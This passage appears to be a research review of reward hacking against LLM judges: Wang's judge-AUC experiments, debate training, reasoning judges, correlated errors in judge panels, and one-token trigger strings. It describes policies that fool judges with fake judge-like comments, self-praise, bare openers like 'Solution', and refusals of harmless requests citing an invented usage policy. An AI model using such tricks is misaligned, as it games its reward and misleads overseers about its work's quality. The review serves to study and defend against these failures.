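Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, measured judges this way before training and then tracked their false positives during training. The two policies were Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. After fine-tuning on 2,000 worked solutions from GSM8K, they solved 33% and 61% of 200 test problems. Each frozen judge received a problem and the policy's solution but not the correct answer. It judged, without reasoning first, whether the final answer was correct, and the reward depended on how strongly it favoured "Yes" over "No". Wang trained the policies with GRPO for 150 to 250 steps without a KL penalty.

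Wang set each judge's threshold so that it accepted 80% of the policy's correct answers at the start. A judge that starts with many false positives has less room to get worse, so the paper reports a "fooled fraction":

(false-positive rate now − rate at the start) / (1 − rate at the start)

If the rate in the example rose from 0.40 to 0.85, the fooled fraction would be 0.45 / 0.60, or 0.75. The table lists all 12 pairs in order of the judge's AUC, with each pair's average fooled fraction over steps 101 to 150, which Wang calls the plateau.

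| Judge | Policy | AUC at start | False-positive rate at start | Plateau | Test accuracy, start to step 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 0.5 billion | 0.885 | 0.161 | 0.374 | 33% to 33% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 1.5 billion | 0.873 | 0.218 | 0.414 | 61% to 61% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 0.5 billion | 0.844 | 0.265 | 0.816 | 33% to 25% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 0.5 billion | 0.842 | 0.282 | 0.673 | 33% to 30% |
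| OLMo 2, 7 billion | 0.5 billion | 0.829 | 0.268 | 0.853 | 33% to 21% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 1.5 billion | 0.808 | 0.359 | 0.654 | 61% to 59% |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 0.5 billion | 0.762 | 0.450 | 0.834 | 33% to 11% |
| OLMo 2, 1 billion | 0.5 billion | 0.759 | 0.430 | 0.989 | 33% to 2% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 0.5 billion | 0.740 | 0.449 | 0.975 | 33% to 9% |
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion | 1.5 billion | 0.702 | 0.547 | 0.980 | 61% to 47% |
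| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 1.5 billion | 0.697 | 0.539 | 0.802 | 61% to 44% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 1.5 billion | 0.677 | 0.555 | 0.965 | 61% to 43% |

Policies exploited judges with a higher AUC less deeply. The Spearman correlation between AUC and the plateau was −0.69, where −1 would mean exactly opposite rankings. By the end, the 1.5-billion-parameter judge paired with a policy of its own size accepted 98% of wrong answers. The share of the smaller policy's test answers that the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge accepted rose from 57% to 91%, while accuracy fell. Even the best judge accepted about half of all wrong answers by the end, and its policies were no more accurate than before.

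This differs from over-optimisation as Gao and colleagues measured it, because there was no clear early gain that could later be lost. Average test accuracy did not rise by more than 4 points at any check in any pair, and 4 points is about the size of the sampling error. Wang therefore treats the runs as a measure of how fast and how far a policy exploits errors that the judge had from the start.

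The training recipe might have been too short to teach the policies anything, so Wang ran it again with a reward for matching the known answers. The larger policy gained 5.4 points on 500 test problems, so its earlier lack of progress was due to the judge. The smaller policy gained 2.2 points, which could be chance, so its flat accuracy under the better judges may have another cause.

The exploits looked like ordinary mistakes. In one accepted solution, three children draw 5, 8 and 28 pictures, and the policy works out each number correctly but adds them up to 31 instead of 41. Wang and an AI agent read 220 accepted wrong answers, of which 127 set the problem up wrongly and 54 made arithmetic errors. Padding didn't explain why wrong answers were accepted, since in most pairs the accepted wrong answer was shorter than the rejected one.

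A judge's size predicted its resistance well only within a model family. Against the same small policy, judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters reached plateaus of 0.374 (Qwen2.5), 0.673 (Llama) and 0.853 (OLMo 2). The most resistant judge came from the policy's own family, so using a judge from a different developer gave no visible protection here.

### The judge's skill or its lead over the policy

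A rival account is that the gap in capability between the judge and the policy matters most. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, argue that reward hacking gets worse precisely when the judge is weaker than the policy. That would be a serious problem for anyone using an older model to supervise the training of a newer one.

Their experiments at Google DeepMind recreated that situation with maths problems of roughly competition difficulty. The policy was a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, and the frozen judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which could solve about 67% of the problems itself. The policy started slightly below that level and soon passed it. The reward was the share of the judge's eight separate verdicts that favoured the policy, and the known answers were used only for evaluation.

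With the judge alone, the policy's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. The policy learned to insert comments written to look like the judge's own, and 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its answers contained them. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. When the researchers weakened the judge further by turning off its reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words, the hacking happened faster.

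Both accounts predict this last result, because weakening a judge makes it less skilled both in absolute terms and relative to the policy. Telling the accounts apart requires pairs in which the two factors point in opposite directions. Wang chose two such comparisons before running them, and the table below shows the first.

| | 0.5-billion policy, 3-billion judge | 1.5-billion policy, 7-billion judge |
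|---|---|---|
| Judge's size relative to the policy's | 6.3 times | 4.9 times |
| Judge's AUC | 0.844 | 0.873 |
| Steps until the fooled fraction reached 0.5 | 26 | 90 |
| Plateau | 0.816 | 0.414 |

The policy fooled the judge in the first column 3.5 times sooner than the other judge. If the gap determined how quickly a judge was fooled, the first judge should have lasted at least as long. The second contrast showed a smaller difference in the same direction. These results fit Gao's finding that the proxy's size mattered much more than the policy's.

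The evidence against the gap account is still limited. With 12 pairs, Wang could not statistically separate the effect of AUC from that of the gap on either the depth or the speed of exploitation. Neither factor's correlation with speed was clearly different from zero. Several pairs share a judge or a policy, so the reported intervals are too narrow. The judges also worked without reasoning, on one set of school problems.

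More importantly, the experiment barely covers the case that worries Kenton and colleagues. Only one judge was smaller than its policy, the Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters, and it solved 58.5% of the test problems, nearly as many as the policy. The policy fooled it about as fast and as deeply as it did the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen judge, but the plateaus were so close to 1 that any effect of the capability gap would have been hard to see. The judge's own skill may matter most while the judge is ahead, and a different problem may begin once the policy overtakes it.

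Kenton and colleagues found a way to help a weaker judge by also using the policy as a critic, which argues that a solution is wrong and is rewarded when the judge agrees. The judge reads the solution and the critique before giving its verdict. Peak accuracy rose from 72.6% to 74.7%, compared with 77.3% for a policy rewarded with the known answers. Accuracy then stayed near its peak instead of falling. With the weakened judge, letting the policy reply to the critique nearly restored the accuracy reached with the stronger judge.

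The judge in this design is separate, but the critic shares the policy's weights. The judge therefore gets some benefit from the policy's knowledge, which is the main argument for sharing a network. In preliminary runs, a critic that stayed frozen while the policy trained did no better than no critic. Without a word limit, the critic soon won almost every debate by writing at length, because the judge was biased towards long critiques.

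### Judges that reason before they score

The judges in Wang's experiment gave their verdicts without working through the solution. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, asked whether reasoning first makes a judge harder to exploit. They treated gpt-oss-120b, a large open model from OpenAI, as the gold standard and used its scores, from 0 to 9, to fine-tune smaller Qwen3 judges. Some judges learned to give a score directly, while others learned to reason first, by imitating the gold judge's reasoning and then through reinforcement learning on its scores. The team then trained policies with 4 to 8 billion parameters against each judge for up to 1,200 steps.

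Every policy trained against a judge without reasoning eventually earned close to the maximum score from that judge, while its gold score peaked and then fell. Larger judges, up to 14 billion parameters, raised the peak and delayed the fall but did not prevent it, and neither did a KL penalty. With a reasoning judge of only 4 billion parameters, the gold score kept rising. The table lists these outcomes and each judge's agreement with the gold judge on a fixed set of answers, where 100 is perfect agreement.

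| Judge | Agreement with the gold judge | Policy's gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 14 billion, no reasoning | 87.8 | Peaks, then falls |
| 14 billion, no reasoning, with rubrics from the gold judge | 89.7 | Peaks, then falls |
| 8 billion, reasoning, without imitating the gold judge | 86.0 | Peaks, then falls |
| 4 billion, reasoning, imitating the gold judge | 85.9 | Keeps rising |
| 8 billion, reasoning, imitating the gold judge | 89.3 | Keeps rising |

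How closely a judge agreed with the gold judge on ordinary answers did not show whether it was safe. The 14-billion-parameter judge agreed with the gold judge more closely than the 4-billion-parameter judge did, but it still led to severe hacking.

The rising gold scores were also misleading. Liu and colleagues read more than 100 answers from the Llama policy trained with the 4-billion-parameter judge, and all of them followed the same pattern. The policy refused a harmless request, such as one for a 350-word essay on good habits, and cited an invented usage policy. It then marked the end of its response and added an assessment praising the refusal. The gold judge gave these answers high scores, even after the team rewrote its prompt to target the trick. GPT-4.1, which grades the Arena-Hard test, preferred this policy's creative writing to a Gemini model's about 90% of the time.

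So the small reasoning judge produced a policy that was no better but could also deceive a much larger judge. The last three rows of the table suggest a possible reason. Only judges that had imitated the gold judge's reasoning led to high gold scores. They may also have picked up its blind spots, in which case an answer that deceived one judge would tend to deceive the other.

A gold standard that resembles the training judge can therefore hide the damage. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) gives an example from medical consultation, where a policy trained on rubric scores improved on those scores and wrote four times as much as before. Two judges from other model families, shown the answers without a rubric, preferred the untrained model, one in about two-thirds of pairs and the other in nearly all. A judge from the same family as the training reward also found a loss, but a smaller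 one. In dialogue and creative writing, both outside judges preferred the trained policy.

### Why a panel is worth less than its size

One way to address a single judge's blind spots is to use several judges. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* by repeating Gao's experiment with groups of five reward models. The models in each group were trained on the same data and differed only in their random seeds, which set the scoring layer's starting values and the order of the examples. The researchers combined the five scores by taking the average, the lowest score, or the average minus a penalty for disagreement.

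Suppose a good answer gets a score of 2 from all five models, while a bad one gets 1 from four of them and 7 from the fifth.

| Rule | Good answer | Bad answer |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 2 | 2.2 |
| Lowest score | 2 | 1 |
| Average minus half the variance | 2 | −0.68 |

A single faulty model is enough to make the average favour the bad answer. Under the other two rules, the good answer wins because at least one model gives the bad answer a low score. If all five models gave the bad answer a 7, every rule would favour it.

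In some runs, 25% of the labels were deliberately wrong, to imitate disagreement among annotators. With best-of-n sampling, averaging still over-optimised on these noisy labels, while the two cautious rules did not. With PPO, the cautious rules reduced over-optimisation, and adding a small KL penalty removed it. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large to remove it, which lowered its gold reward.

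These models shared a pretrained starting point and a set of labels, so they would have shared any bias in either. More varied groups, such as Eisenstein's ensembles and RLME's panel of judges, also shared some errors.

Newer work puts numbers on the overlap. If k judges make errors of similar size, and the average correlation between two judges' errors is ρ, then together they carry about as much information as

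k / (1 + (k − 1) × ρ)

independent judges. With no correlation, nine judges count as nine. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured the correlation for nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The task was to decide how one sentence relates to another, for instance whether it follows from it or contradicts it, and the majority view of 100 human annotators counted as the truth. The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges carried the information of 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18. Adding more judges with the same correlation would never take the total past 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6.

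The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single judge was right 71.8% of the time. Independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, when fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. Some of these shared errors may come from the task, since people disagreed to a moderate or high degree on two-thirds of the items. But Kohli found almost the same number of independent votes, 2.0, on RewardBench, where judges pick the better of two answers. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) estimated that ten open models were equivalent to 3.5 independent judges on the same benchmark, and found that changing the model family, prompt style or training seed did not remove the shared errors.

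Choosing more capable judges can increase the overlap in errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models are more likely to make the same mistakes. Two models from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same wrong answer on more than 99% of the questions that both got wrong. Developers may therefore have to trade off a judge's capability against its difference from the policy.

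A majority vote can also do worse than the best member of the panel. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models reached 84.3% accuracy, against 90.5% for the best of them. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but the vote did not always pick it because the models that were wrong mostly chose the same wrong option.

All these figures come from fixed sets of questions. Training shifts the policy towards whatever scores well, so the figures probably overstate how long a panel will stay reliable.

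### Which errors a policy can reach

Reward models make errors both on text close to what a policy would normally write and on text very unlike it. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (Zhang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of the second kind, showing that a reward model at the top of a public benchmark can score meaningless text above GPT-5's answers. Random text scored poorly, though, and finding the exceptions took a dedicated search.

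*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a training run that collapsed while a 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model was judging the policy's answers against the correct ones. The policy's answers had shrunk to fewer than 30 tokens and consisted of openings such as "Solution" or "Thought process:" with no solution after them, but the judge marked them correct.

A policy that solves problems step by step can easily reach these phrases, because it already begins many answers with them and only has to stop early. The researchers tested ten such strings, some of them just a punctuation mark, on five sets of questions. The 72-billion-parameter judge accepted them 66.8% of the time on average. The 7-billion model from the same family accepted them 12.6% of the time, although it was less accurate on ordinary answers. Asking the smaller judge to reason first and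 taking a majority of five verdicts raised its rate to 40.4%.

Adding 20,000 examples to a judge's training data, each the first sentence of a solution labelled as wrong, fixed this flaw almost entirely. The resulting judges accepted the ten strings less than 1% of the time on average, although none of the strings were in the added data, and they remained about as accurate on ordinary answers. A judge's training data can evidently matter more than the judge's size.

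Self-praise is another easy exploit. It appeared in the Llama policy's assessments of its own refusals, and other teams have seen it with separate judges. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes a model that learns to predict what a computer system would return after an agent's action, such as the output of a command. The policy learned to add phrases to its predictions saying that the operation had succeeded and every field was correct, because the judge then gave higher marks. The developers let a rule-based check supply a tenth of the reward mix, required an exact match wherever only one output was possible, and showed the judge only the prediction. In *OPD Before RL* (2026), a policy was trained on rubric scores, and its answers increasingly included claims that they met the rubric, even when the requested derivation was missing. After 600 steps, all eight answers got full marks on 41.2% of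 the prompts, so the rubric scores no longer distinguished them.

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, used the idea of reach to make a prediction. A policy is rewarded for a loophole only when it writes the pattern and the judge accepts it. Exposure, the paper's term for the expected number of rewarded answers per training step, is therefore the number of answers in the step, times the share that follow the pattern, times the judge's false-positive rate for that pattern. In this hypothetical example, the patterns compete in steps of 256 answers, as in the experiments.

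| Pattern | Share of the policy's answers | Judge accepts | Rewarded answers per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4% | 30% | 3.1 |
| B | 0.3% | 85% | 0.7 |

The judge is far more vulnerable to B, but the policy should find A first.

To test this, the team trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on maths problems against seven judges that could see the correct answers. The team chose 14 known patterns, including the trigger strings. The policy produced them on its own only 19 times in about 175,000 answers, so the team mixed them into the policy's earlier fine-tuning data at different rates. The policy exploited a loophole in 12 of the 36 main runs. The first loophole it exploited had the highest exposure in all 12 runs, but the highest false-positive rate in only six. The team recorded its predictions for six further runs before training, and all six were right.

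The same arithmetic roughly explains why the weaker judges in Wang's experiment failed so quickly. At the start, about 78% of the smaller policy's training answers were wrong, and the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen judge accepted 45% of wrong answers, so it accepted around 22 wrong answers among the 64 in each step. For the 7-billion-parameter judge, the figure is about 8. The policy was already writing the wrong solutions that the judges accepted, so it did not have to discover anything unusual.

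On this account, a judge that differs from the policy helps to the extent that its errors fall on answers the policy seldom writes. A judge can also help by making few errors of the relevant kind, even if it is small. The most resistant of the four main judges in Lyu and colleagues' tests was xVerify, a model with 0.5 billion parameters built specifically to check answers. It accepted no pattern on more than 0.4% of problems, and no policy exploited it. Another of the four was more accurate than the model it was fine-tuned from (97.9% against 93.3%) but easier to exploit. On hard problems, the policy exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs and the original in only one.

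The method covers only patterns that someone has already listed, and a larger policy might find others. The policies exploited loopholes only on hard problems, where few honest answers earned a reward, so an accepted trick stood out in its group. The predictions also cover only the first loophole a policy exploits. In a few runs, the policy later switched to a second pattern that it had rarely written before training but that the judge accepted more often.
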